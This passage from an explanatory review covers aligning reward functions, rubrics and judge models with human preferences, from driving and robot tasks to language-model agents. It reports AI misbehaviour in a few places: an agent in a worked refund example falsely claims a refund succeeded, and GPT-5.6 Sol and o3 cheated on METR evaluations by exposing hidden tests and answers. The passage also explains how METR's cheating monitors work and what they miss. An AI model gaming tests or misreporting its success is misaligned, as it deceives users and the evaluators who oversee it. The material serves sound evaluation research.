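| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
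| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (door) or random (runner) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

TAC gave a perfect score to four of the five reward functions, including one with a large bonus that would divert an agent from the task, whereas PPAC separated them. Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise preferences carry too little information for fine distinctions, but the pairs were easy to rank. Each pair compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained version of the same agent, so almost any reasonable reward would rank them correctly. TAC might also have separated the functions if the ranking had included an agent that pursued the bonus instead of the task.

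PPAC also requires more than TAC does. The designer needs an environment to run the new policies in, and people often compare two mediocre trajectories, neither from an expert. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scarce data can make the value estimates inaccurate and that a high score holds only for the behaviour the trajectories cover. The policies range from the rejected behaviour to the preferred one, so they probably won't include a strange exploit that appears in neither. For a designer with a few dozen human judgements, TAC on a varied set of trajectories looks like the better choice.

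### Finding the cause of a misordered pair

A score of 0.55 doesn't show what to change in the metric. One participant in the Hungry-Thirsty study liked the plot because it showed which trajectories were out of order, and so "what behavior the reward function was favoring". A list of the misordered pairs and wrong ties, with the attribute values of both trajectories side by side, provides the same information.

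If two trajectories match on every attribute and people still prefer one of them, as with drives C and D, the metric is missing an attribute. An attribute is probably also missing if the preferred trajectory is worse on some attributes and better on none, because no sensible weights could rank it higher. Knox and colleagues judged that all ten driving rewards they studied lacked at least one attribute that matters, such as the passengers' experience. The rewards most often included time, collisions and progress.

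A wrong weight is the more likely explanation when each trajectory is better on a different attribute. Drive B covers 4 km more than drive A but has one more collision, so the metric correctly ranks A higher only if it subtracts more than 4 points for a collision. Each such pair limits the possible weights, and if no set of weights satisfies all the limits, something other than the weights is wrong. The designer should also check that training uses the intended weights. Knox warns about clipping, a common step that cuts extreme rewards down to a fixed range. If a crash subtracts 1,000,000 points and an arrival adds 1, clipping to between −1 and 1 makes them equally important.

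Double counting happens when two attributes measure the same outcome. Knox and colleagues give the example of a metric that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Damage to the car then counts twice, while harm to a pedestrian counts once. The misordered pairs would tend to be ones where the metric penalises a scraped bumper more harshly than people do. Deleting either attribute would leave something out, because repair costs also cover ordinary wear and collisions also cover injuries. It is better to split the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other property and damage to the car, then drop the last part.

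The metric misranks other pairs because it rewards a method instead of an outcome. Knox and colleagues found such rewards in 13 of the 19 driving papers. Some penalised leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead. Avoiding these is a reasonable habit, but a car that changes lanes to give an erratic pedestrian more room would lose points for it. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten they studied closely, and none of those eight separated these rewards from the real goal or showed that the rewards were harmless.

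Knox's slides give a small example of a metric going badly wrong. An agent in a grid should reach a goal as quickly as possible. Subtracting 1 point per step works, because the return is then the negative of the time taken. Giving 1 point for each step towards the goal fails, though it looks similar, because an agent can collect more by stepping back and forth than by arriving. The designer can find this kind of fault by removing the suspect term and checking whether the metric then ranks the misordered pairs correctly.

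A metric can also include an attribute but measure it badly. Knox and colleagues consider scoring progress as the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although the researchers would much rather use the second. Reweighting progress can't fix this, because the designer has to decide what being dropped halfway is worth.

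When no pair in the collection isolates the suspected cause, the designer can take a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, edit it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and score both versions. If the original scores higher, the metric is probably rewarding the bad behaviour.

### When episode length does the work

Agreement also needs diagnosis, because a metric can rank trajectories correctly for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. In the door task, the constant reward contained no information about keys or doors, yet it ranked every pair backwards instead of at random, probably because the better agent finished sooner and so collected less reward. With its sign reversed, the constant reward would presumably have had a perfect TAC just by measuring time.

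*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) found this problem in published metrics for robot arms. Researchers use these metrics to select good demonstrations for a robot to imitate, on the theory that skilled operators move smoothly. One metric, Spectral Arc Length (SAL), breaks the speed of the robot's hand into frequencies and penalises movements with a long, jagged spectrum.

The main test used demonstrations of moving a can, and the dataset's creators had graded the operators as better, okay or worse. Bassi measured how often a random demonstration by a better operator outscored a random one by a worse operator, where 0.5 is chance. SAL scored 0.952, which would be a TAC of about 0.90 on the same pairs if there were no ties. But episode length alone scored 0.957. Worse operators took 304 steps on average and better ones took 143, and SAL adds up more terms for a longer recording,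 regardless of how smooth the movement is.

Bassi then compared only demonstrations of similar length. In the narrowest band, between 140 and 175 steps, SAL fell to 0.628, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Mean jerk, a crude measure of how abruptly acceleration changes, rose from 0.584 to 0.896. That band contained only 40 demonstrations, seven of them by worse operators, so the exact figures are uncertain. But SAL fell steadily and jerk generally rose as the bands narrowed, and a second task gave a similar result. Dividing SAL by episode length also lowered it to 0.582.

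Length could not explain the results on another dataset, because all 3,900 of its machine-generated attempts were exactly 150 steps long. Each attempt was labelled by whether the robot succeeded. SAL scored 0.454, slightly worse than chance. Another published metric, Trajectory-Envelope Distance (TED), scored 0.376, so it tended to favour failures. TED penalises movements that stray from a smoothed copy of the path. In the examples that Bassi inspected, a successful grasp required a large, committed movement, while a failed robot hovered in place and opened and closed its gripper, so TED rewarded a way of moving that didn't go with success. Robots trained to imitate the half of the attempts that TED rated best succeeded 24 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for robots trained on a random half.

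This is a preprint by one independent researcher, who rebuilt TED from its published description, and the labels are grades and outcomes instead of judgements of pairs. The length check is still worth copying because it takes little work. A designer can calculate TAC for episode length alone and, if it comes close to the metric's TAC, recalculate both on pairs of similar length. People may prefer shorter trips, so a drop in the metric's TAC doesn't always mean that the metric is bad. If they do, the designer should include time as an attribute with its own weight, so that this preference isn't attributed to a measure of smoothness.

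## Revising the metric by hand

Once a designer knows why a pair is out of order, they choose a repair. Knox sketches a procedure in his slides, but warns that nobody has yet established best practices for writing reward functions. The designer starts with the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, and finds a per-step version of each that adds up to its value for the whole trajectory. For example, the metres covered in each step add up to the length of the drive. The designer then combines the outcomes in a formula with adjustable weights, tunes the weights until the formula orders outcomes and gambles as people do, and evaluates the result. At any point, the designer may learn something that requires returning to an earlier stage.

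Knox recommends a weighted sum and tells designers to "stubbornly try to make it work". Each weight sets a trade-off that people can debate, such as how many kilometres of progress one collision cancels out, and each judgement becomes a simple inequality. Knox also favours returns with a plain meaning. For example, if an agent receives 1 point for winning a game and nothing otherwise, its average return is its probability of winning. For driving, Knox and colleagues propose measuring returns in money, which would make every weight a price.

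### Matching the edit to the cause

Knox and colleagues suggest repairs for common faults. The first four rows below follow their advice, and the last two extend it to other faults that can make the metric rank two trajectories in the wrong order.

| Cause | Edit |
|---|---|
| Missing attribute | Add it |
| Wrong weight | Change the weight until the order and the indifference point both match people's |
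| Same outcome counted twice | Remove the overlap |
| Reward for a method instead of an outcome | Delete it, or move it to a separate shaping function |
| Outcome measured badly | Redefine the measurement, then tune its weight again |
| Clipping or discounting | Change the training settings and leave the weights alone |

People often reward an agent for using a particular method because this speeds up learning, so deleting that reward can make learning much slower. Knox therefore suggests writing the true reward without such hints, then adding the hints as a second function and plotting both returns during training. If the return with hints keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is earning reward from the hints instead of doing the task.

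Designers can't add an outcome to the metric if the system can't measure it, and Knox notes that a learning system can't measure every outcome people value. For example, if a car has no sensor for its passengers' fear, the designer can't penalize it for frightening them, even when many preference pairs show that the metric should include that penalty. The designer then has to find a substitute measurement, which is a new proxy with its own faults, or keep people involved in the evaluation.

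Designers will also think of edits while watching a trained agent. Knox and colleagues advise using the agent's behaviour only to improve how the reward measures outcomes, or to tune the separate hints. If a trained car brakes too hard, for example, the designer should check how much passengers mind hard braking. Raising the penalty until this particular car behaves well would fit the metric to one agent.

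### Revising the four-drive metric

The example metric needs two edits: a heavier collision weight, to put the crash (B) below the parked car (A), and an attribute for hard brakes, to separate the smooth drive (C) from the jerky one (D):

G = kilometres − c × collisions − b × hard brakes

Here c is the collision weight and b the brake weight. The parked car still scores 0 and the smooth drive 5. The crash now scores 4 − c, and the jerky drive, with its three hard brakes, scores 5 − 3b. People rank the drives C, D, A, B, which gives six inequalities.

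| Judgement | Inequality | Limit on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| C over D | 5 > 5 − 3b | b > 0 |
| C over A | 5 > 0 | none |
| C over B | 5 > 4 − c | c > −1 |
| D over A | 5 − 3b > 0 | b < 5/3 |
| D over B | 5 − 3b > 4 − c | c > 3b − 1 |
| A over B | 0 > 4 − c | c > 4 |

Any collision weight c above 4 with a brake weight b between 0 and 5/3 satisfies all six conditions. The limit from ranking D over B is redundant, because 3b − 1 stays below 4 whenever b is below 5/3. With c = 5 and b = 1, the four drives score 5, 2, 0 and −1, which matches the order people gave, and the TAC rises from 0.55 to 1.

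The upper limit on b shows why a designer should rescore every pair after an edit. A brake weight of 2 would correctly separate the smooth drive from the jerky one, but it would also lower the jerky drive's score to −1, below that of a car that never moved.

Brake weights of 0.1 and 1.5 are both within the limits and fit these judgements equally well, so the designer needs another pair of drives to compare. Suppose a fifth drive covers 4 km smoothly, then stops safely short of its destination, and scores 4. If people prefer it to the jerky drive, then 4 > 5 − 3b, so b must exceed 1/3. If they prefer the jerky drive, b must be less than 1/3. The most useful new pairs are the ones the remaining candidate metrics rank differently.

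The brake count is also somewhat suspect, because it stands in for discomfort and braking hard is sometimes the right thing to do. With c = 5 and b = 1.5, four hard brakes cost 6 points and a collision costs 5, so a car that hit something would outscore one that avoided it by braking hard four times. The six judgements could not reveal this, because none of the drives included a car that had to brake to avoid a crash.

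### How much risk the weights allow

A TAC of 1 on six pairs sounds like success, but a collision weight of 5 is absurdly low. Suppose each trip either goes like the smooth drive or ends like the crash, and the car succeeds with probability p. Setting out and staying parked score the same on average when

5p + (4 − 5)(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/6. The metric would therefore favour setting out until five drives in six ended like B.

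A better weight comes from people's indifference point. If they are indifferent when a share q of drives ends like B, the same calculation gives c = 5/q − 1.

| Share of drives ending like B at which people are indifferent | Collision weight |
|---|---|
| 5 in 6 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 49 |
| 1 in 100 | 499 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,999 |

All four weights rank the four drives identically, so they all have a TAC of 1 on the original pairs, even though the last weight is about a thousand times the first. Ranking outcomes that are sure to happen fixes their order but not how much risk is acceptable. A single judgement about a gamble narrows the range of acceptable risk. For example, if people would rather the car stayed parked than took a trip with a one-in-ten chance of ending like B, c must be above 49.

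Each kilometre earns 1 point, so the collision weight c is also the distance in kilometres that the car must average between collisions for driving to be worthwhile. A car that crashes once in 1,000 drives makes 999 trips of 5 km and one of 4 km, so it averages one collision per 4,999 km. The designer can therefore compare c directly with the distances that human drivers cover between collisions.

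A heavy weight on rare failures such as crashes means that evaluation needs more test drives. A car that crashes once in 1,000 drives has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 test drives without a crash. Its average score would then look excellent because the test was too short, even though the metric was right.

### Practitioners tuning eight weights

The four-drive metric has two unknown weights and can be solved on paper. Muslimani and colleagues gave practitioners eight unknown weights in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a craft must land on a pad between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of progress towards the pad, changes in speed, tilt and leg contact, use of the main and side engines, crashes and safe landings.

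Eleven people took part, all with advanced degrees and experience of applying reinforcement learning. One of the researchers, acting as the domain expert, had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs. Participants adjusted the weights until they were satisfied, without training an agent. After every change, all 11 saw the return of both trajectories in each pair, so they could check whether the weights agreed with the expert's judgement. Six of them, chosen at random, also saw the TAC. The study therefore tests whether a single summary number helps people who already have the judgements.

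The researchers then trained agents on each final reward function and measured how often they touched down on the pad. The average rate was 0.63 for the group with TAC feedback and 0.20 for the group without, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.20. People with TAC feedback also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. They made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 in the other group, but individual totals ranged from 5 to 89, so this difference means little.

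The appendix lists every participant's result, shown here in order of TAC.

| Saw TAC? | Final TAC | Landing success | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.81 | 0.99 | 89 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 1.00 | 80 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 0.60 | 19 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 0.17 | 55 |
| No | 0.68 | 0.00 | 8 |
| No | 0.64 | 0.99 | 86 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 1.00 | 5 |
| No | 0.61 | 0.00 | 21 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0.00 | 16 |
| No | 0.41 | 0.00 | 54 |
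| No | 0.24 | 0.00 | 79 |

One of the five people without feedback produced that group's whole average. If one more had found similar weights, the average would have doubled to 0.40. The difference in landing success is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that feedback can't hurt. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show how large the benefit is.

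The individual rows show that a low TAC score reliably predicted failure here. All three functions below 0.5 failed completely, and each had a weight with the wrong sign. Two rewarded the craft for moving away from the pad, and the third awarded 20 points for a crash. Scores between 0.6 and 0.7 didn't predict success at all, since two functions in that range landed almost every time and two never did.

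The function with a TAC of 0.73 and a success rate of 0.17 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It gave the same score for landing in the wrong place as for landing on the pad, and it gave the agent no guidance before touchdown. Either flaw could explain the low success rate. The lack of guidance would be a problem of learning rather than alignment, and Knox's separate hints are meant to address problems of that kind.

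Agents trained on the environment's default reward landed on the pad every time. That reward uses the same eight attributes, so the participants who failed had only the weights wrong. When Muslimani and colleagues used an algorithm to fit the weights to the 148 judgements, the success rate averaged 0.70, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for hand-tuning with TAC.

### Revisions written by a language model

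Tuning weights can't supply an attribute that nobody thought of, but a language model can rewrite the whole formula, as code, in response to people's preferences. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, In-Context Preference Learning. The model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, reads a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each. A person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and worst. The model then writes six more functions based on the two that trained those agents, a record of how their components changed during training, and a summary of how earlier winners differed. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the winners.

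Each of the five rounds takes nine comparisons to choose the best and worst of six videos, and choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. Yu and colleagues compared this process with PrefPPO, which learns a reward model from pairwise comparisons without a written formula. The main tests used the task's own score in place of a person's judgements. The table shows three of the nine tasks, in which a four-legged robot and a humanoid learn to run and a robotic hand learns to turn an object. Each figure is the best result from five runs, and higher is better.

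| Method | Four-legged robot | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefPPO, 49 comparisons | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| PrefPPO, 15,000 comparisons | 4.63 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| Language model without feedback | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 |
| ICPL, simulated preferences | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |
| ICPL, human preferences | 11.14 | 8.39 | 10.74 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30-fold. But most of the advantage came from the functions GPT-4 wrote without any feedback. The best of 30 such functions, shown in the third row, beat PrefPPO with 15,000 comparisons. The same was true on all seven tasks where the methods' scores differed, and against two other preference-learning methods. PrefPPO started from nothing, while GPT-4 was given the code and had considerable prior information about robots. The comparison is therefore strong evidence for starting from a sensible written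 metric, but much weaker evidence that the language model learned efficiently from preferences.

With simulated preferences, the average score rose over the rounds on the two tasks the researchers examined. Human preferences helped less. Five volunteers worked on five tasks, and on three of them Yu and colleagues count the results as better than those without feedback. On all five, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the runs without feedback.

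People contributed more when the goal was hard to put into a formula. For one task, the researchers asked for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human". The model's functions usually produced a jump in which the humanoid lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer passed over a humanoid that left the ground this way and chose one that tried to use both legs but never took off. A metric that rewarded height off the ground would have scored that choice lower. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. Twenty other volunteers then compared the final video with the best one produced without feedback, and 17 preferred the final video. That result is convincing for those two videos, but it is a single comparison.

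ICPL lacks the main convenience of hand revision, because every round trains six new agents and the person waits several hours for the videos. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* reduces the training by having a language model write more functions than it needs and training agents only on those that pass the TAC screening. A model that can interpret video does most of the judging by comparing the trained agents in pairs, and a person only comments in writing on the winner. The comment, the winning function and its training record go into the next request to the language model.

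Methods from 2026 go further. *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that breaks a task into parts, watches trajectories, summarises what went wrong and edits the reward code. *CoRe* (2026) keeps preference labels and uses them to search among functions that a language model has refined. It also adds a learned reward to cover what the code misses.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) addresses revisions that make things worse. The system stores every reward function it has tried in a tree, along with the agent trained on it, a video model's description of the agent's behaviour and notes on what the last edit changed. One language model proposes the next edit, another criticises the proposal and a third decides. The models can return to any earlier function, so later edits don't have to build on a bad one. A designer working by hand could usefully keep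 the same kind of record.

In ROOT, people judge only the finished behaviour. They preferred it to the behaviour from competing methods in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, and the lower figure is close to chance. The gains look larger when a video model scores how well the behaviour matches the request. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5 on this score, against 3.56 for the best competitor, but the score is not an independent check because a video model also guided the search. On a task where a four-legged robot had to crawl sideways like a crab, ROOT scored 4.44 and a competitor called Text2Reward scored 2.72. Text2Reward nevertheless did better on a measure of the robot's foot contacts, with 65 per cent against ROOT's 48.

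## Revising rubrics and automatic judges for language-model agents

A language-model agent's trajectory is a log of messages and tool calls. It might contain a customer's complaint, a search of the order database, an error from the payment system and a reassuring final message. Designers usually score the log in one of three ways. A pass/fail check is a program that inspects the result, for example by running tests on the agent's code. A *rubric* is a set of written criteria that a person or model uses to score the log. A *judge model* is a language model that reads the log and scores it against a rubric.

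Revising the metric now mostly means editing text. The designer can add or delete a criterion, reword it so that it refers to something visible in the log, or change how the scores for separate criteria combine. The judge model is also a new source of error, because it can misapply a sound rubric and so misorder a pair. To tell whether the rubric or the judge caused the error, the designer can ask a person to apply the same rubric to the same logs. If the person gives the same scores as the judge, the rubric is wrong, and if the scores differ, the rubric needs clearer wording or the designer needs a better judge.

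### A refund that never happened

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for a shop. The rubric gives 1 point for checking the customer's identity, 2 points for telling the customer that the refund has gone through, and 1 point for a clear and polite final message. A person ranks four of the agent's logs.

| Log | What happens | Score | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Checks identity, issues the refund and confirms it | 4 | 1st |
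| F | Checks identity, gets an error from the refund tool, says the refund has gone through | 4 | 4th |
| G | Checks identity, gets the same error, admits it and passes the case to staff | 2 | 2nd |
| H | Politely declines to help | 1 | 3rd |

The person puts F last because the customer will wait for money that isn't coming. The rubric ties F with E and places it above G and H, so the TAC is only 1/√30, or about 0.18.

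The fault is in the second criterion, which gives the agent 2 points for claiming a refund. The designer changes it to award those points only if the refund tool confirmed the refund. This lowers F to 2 points, which still ties it with G and leaves it above H, although people consider a false claim worse than no help at all. The designer therefore adds a criterion that subtracts 3 points if the agent reports a refund that the tool didn't confirm. F falls to −1, and all six pairs are in the right order.

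Next, the designer rescores older logs. In one, a customer asks about a refund that staff issued the day before. The agent checks the customer's identity, finds the refund in the order record and correctly says it has gone through. People had judged this log as good as E, and the old rubric gave each 4 points. The new rubric gives this log −1 because the agent never called the refund tool. Both edited criteria should accept confirmation from either the refund tool or the order record. With that wording, the old log scores 4 again, and E to H keep their new scores.

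The designer could instead fail any log that contains a false claim, whatever its other scores. A high politeness score could then not offset a false claim, but the metric would no longer distinguish more serious failures from less serious ones.

False claims like the one in F are uncommon. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of 8,600 real sessions. At that rate, a random sample of 40 logs has about a 45 per cent chance of containing no such case, so a designer should search for them deliberately.

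### When a check passes a cheat

An agent can sometimes pass a pass/fail check without doing the task. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

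METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

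| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both, so the model's rank depends on the scoring rule.

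Counting the attempts as failures makes sense if the question is whether the model did what the task asked. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR's post doesn't explain how it identified the cheating runs, but it probably used a method like the one in its earlier *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). There, staff used two filters to find possible cheating by OpenAI's o3, then reviewed the runs manually. On tasks with open-ended scores, they inspected unusually high-scoring runs. When they found cheating in three groups of tasks, they read every run in those groups and found many more attempts that the score filter had missed, because cheating often fails. Other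 tasks capped the score at 1, so cheating couldn't produce an unusually high score. For those, staff used another language model to search the transcripts for cheating.

Both filters raised many false alarms, so people read the flagged runs, but the filters also missed real cases. When METR compared them on runs from an older model, both found the same two cheats, the monitoring model alone found two more, and the score filter alone found one more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions improvements to the automated monitors, so Sol's runs were probably checked by a better version. If a monitor misses a successful cheat, that run counts as an honest success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on how well detection worked. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also uses model reviewers because it has too many transcripts to read by hand.

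Reviewers then have to decide what counts as cheating. In many runs of one programming task, o3 wrote code to read the answers as if it had access to them, which it did not. METR counted this as reward hacking, but acknowledged that it may not be cheating when there are no answers to read. Sometimes the task is flawed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, includes nine ambiguous problems. Some require an arbitrary answer that an agent could hardly produce without hard-coding it or changing the tests. Cheating was much more common on these problems. A designer who found one would do better to repair it than to penalise the agent.

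### Turning comments into criteria

People often find it easier to say what went wrong in a trajectory than to write a rubric. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build criteria from such comments. For one set of tasks, people who had worked with the agents themselves commented on 197 trajectories. Five of the researchers commented on the rest, including 100 trajectories each from a social-conversation benchmark and two web-browsing benchmarks. Each trajectory received one comment, which took less than five minutes to write.

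The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits each comment into separate points and finds the behaviour that each point refers to. A user who liked a holiday plan but complained that the agent froze at the end has made one positive point and one negative point.
2. A second model groups similar behaviours into criteria. Each criterion has a definition, with examples of good and bad behaviour.
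3. A judge model marks every trajectory +1, −1 or "not applicable" on each criterion.
4. Another model matches the +1 and −1 marks to the points that people made.

*Coverage* is the share of people's points that match a mark of the same sign. *Redundancy* is the share of marks that match none of the points. Suppose people made 10 points about some logs and the judge gave 12 marks, 8 of which each matched a different point. Coverage would be 8/10, or 80 per cent, and redundancy 4/12, or 33 per cent.

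To choose the criteria, AutoLibra generates 20 candidate sets of 4 to 13 criteria each. It keeps the sets whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best, then picks the one with the lowest redundancy. It repeats the search with similar numbers of criteria until the results settle, usually within three rounds.

The best sets covered 88 per cent of people's points on the web-browsing benchmarks but only 60 per cent on social conversations. Coverage was less than 5 per cent worse on held-out trajectories. Removing the examples of good and bad behaviour lowered coverage by up to 30 per cent. Human reviewers checked samples of the models' work and fully accepted 95 per cent of the links between comments and behaviour, 92 per cent of the judge's marks and 90 per cent of the matches. They didn't check the grouping step, because sorting more than 400 points by hand would have taken too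 long.

High coverage means that the criteria capture what people mentioned. The combined score may still rank trajectories differently than people would, so a designer still needs preference pairs to test it. The redundancy measure can also flag criteria that catch errors people miss. If a commenter believed the agent in log F and didn't notice the missing refund, a criterion that caught the false claim would count as redundant.

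AutoLibra missed some known problems. An earlier analysis attributed 25 per cent of failures on one web-browsing benchmark to agents misreading the screen, but AutoLibra produced no criterion for this. That is unsurprising, because the commenters had read the trajectories as text. It also missed rarer behaviour in the social conversations, such as breaking social rules. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote most of the comments themselves and didn't study how the commenters' experience affected the criteria.

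They also used the criteria to improve an agent that plays a puzzle game. Two of the researchers edited the agent's instructions to raise its scores on the criteria, without considering its success rate. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 33 to 53 per cent across 40 tasks, although the comments covered only six of them. This suggests that the criteria measured something useful. But the comparison was with the unedited agent, so part of the gain may have come from two people studying its mistakes.

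### Combining criteria with about 80 labels

Many products collect a thumbs-up or a star rating but no comment. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from labels like these, so it has to find both the criteria and their weights.

A language model first generates 17 candidate metrics. Ten are single criteria for a judge model, five are full rubrics, and the other two are judge prompts that the method tunes or supplements with examples. The researchers also keep a library of 48 published metrics. A search of the candidates and the library selects the 30 that best suit the task. The method then scores the labelled examples with each metric, puts the scores on a common scale and finds weights by partial least squares:

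w = the weights of length 1 that maximise cov(Xw, y)²

X holds the metric scores, with one row per example and one column per metric, and y holds the human labels. In this simple form, each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the labels. The method keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits them again. Finally, it removes any generated metric with a negative weight, because a criterion written to reward quality shouldn't lower the score. A person can then read a report on the remaining metrics.

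These weights are fairly safe to estimate from few labels, but two criteria that measure the same thing will both receive a large weight. Readers of the report should check for this double-counting.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks using Kendall's τ, which, like TAC, measures agreement between two rankings. They compared the method with a single judge prompt that used the original instructions for human raters. The judge models were Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini.

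| Task | Qwen3-32B: single prompt | Qwen3-32B: AutoMetrics | GPT-4o-mini: single prompt | GPT-4o-mini: AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Helpful chatbot replies | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code completion | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel planning | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

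AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but the correlations are modest. Without ties, a correlation of 0.382 would mean agreement on about 69 per cent of pairs.

The method was least reliable on travel planning, which is the task closest to judging an agent and had only 37 training examples. With GPT-4o-mini, the result was indistinguishable from chance, and with Qwen3-32B, the confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. The claim that about 80 labels are enough comes from sentence simplification, chatbot replies and code completion, where results levelled off at around that number, and it may not hold for long logs of tool calls. With fewer than 80 labels, Ryan and colleagues recommend leaving out the published metrics, because some of them will match a small set of labels by luck.

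AutoMetrics was tested on an airline agent in Tau-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to serve simulated customers. The agent attempted each of 25 tasks eight times, and the benchmark's own success check labelled the runs in place of human ratings. AutoMetrics selected five metrics, then dropped two because their weights were negative. An optimiser then rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score on the remaining three.

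After 2,000 runs of optimisation against the learned metric, the agent's success rate on 25 other tasks, measured by the true check, rose from 60 to 72 per cent. Optimising against the true check itself gave 68 per cent, but the margins of error (6 and 11 points) are too wide to call either method better. The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment shows that the metric can replace a check that already exists. It does not show whether the same would work with people's opinions.

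Ryan and colleagues warn that metrics built from only 25 tasks can pick up peculiarities of those tasks. They also found that a metric works less well when run with a language model other than the one that helped build it. A designer who upgrades the judge model should therefore refit the metric.

### Rewriting a rubric from known outcomes

Developers can sometimes use a simulator to check an agent's outcomes, but they can't run that check once the agent is in use. For example, a shop can't issue a real refund just to grade its agent. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, August 2026) presents RubricForge, a method for this situation. Its labels come from the environment, so it aligns a rubric with recorded success rather than human judgement.

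The researchers used 173 Tau-Bench logs, with 85 for training, 26 for validation and 62 for testing, and no task appeared in more than one group. The method starts with a generic rubric, which a judge model uses to score a few training logs. A language model is then given the rubric, the logs the judge got wrong and their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe evidence that a reader could find in the log. After many repetitions, the method selects the version that agrees with the most validation labels. Agreement rose from 17 to 20 of the 26 validation logs.

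The final rubric has five criteria, covering authentication, order details, completion of the request, tool errors and communication. The table shows its results on the 62 test logs (10 successes and 52 failures).

| Judge | Failures wrongly passed | Successes recognised | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 45 of 62 |
| RubricForge | 6 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 48 of 62 |
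| Always answer "fail" | 0 of 52 | 0 of 10 | 52 of 62 |

Quinn and colleagues say false passes fell by roughly half, but they fell by a third, a difference of three logs. The difference in overall agreement isn't statistically significant. They argue that false passes matter more than overall agreement, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use while a false fail only leads to a retry. This is reasonable, but a judge can always avoid false passes by failing everything. With either rubric, the judge missed eight of the ten successes, so neither rubric would be much use for choosing between agents. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both agent and judge, and a stronger judge might do better.

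Results on a simulated shopping task were mixed. RubricForge wrongly passed 22 of 47 failed attempts, compared with 23 for the generic rubric. RubricForge ranked the attempts slightly better, but its scores were further from the true ones on average.

The three failures that only RubricForge caught resemble the invented refund. In one, the agent described how much the customer would save by downgrading a flight but never made the change. In another, it promised that a certificate was available without verifying the order. In the third, the booking tool returned a payment error, but the agent reported a successful booking. Using the new rubric, the judge correctly failed that log, but it mainly cited authentication, which had nothing to do with the payment. Readable criteria therefore help only if somebody checks that the judge's reasons make sense.

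### Criteria that change during grading

These methods treat the labels as fixed, but people's standards can change while they grade. Shankar and colleagues reported this effect, which they called criteria drift, in 2024 after studying how people used their evaluation tool, EvalGen. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also learn which criteria they want by grading. Ryan and colleagues describe EvalGen as proposing criteria from a small amount of human feedback, then refining them with a person's help.

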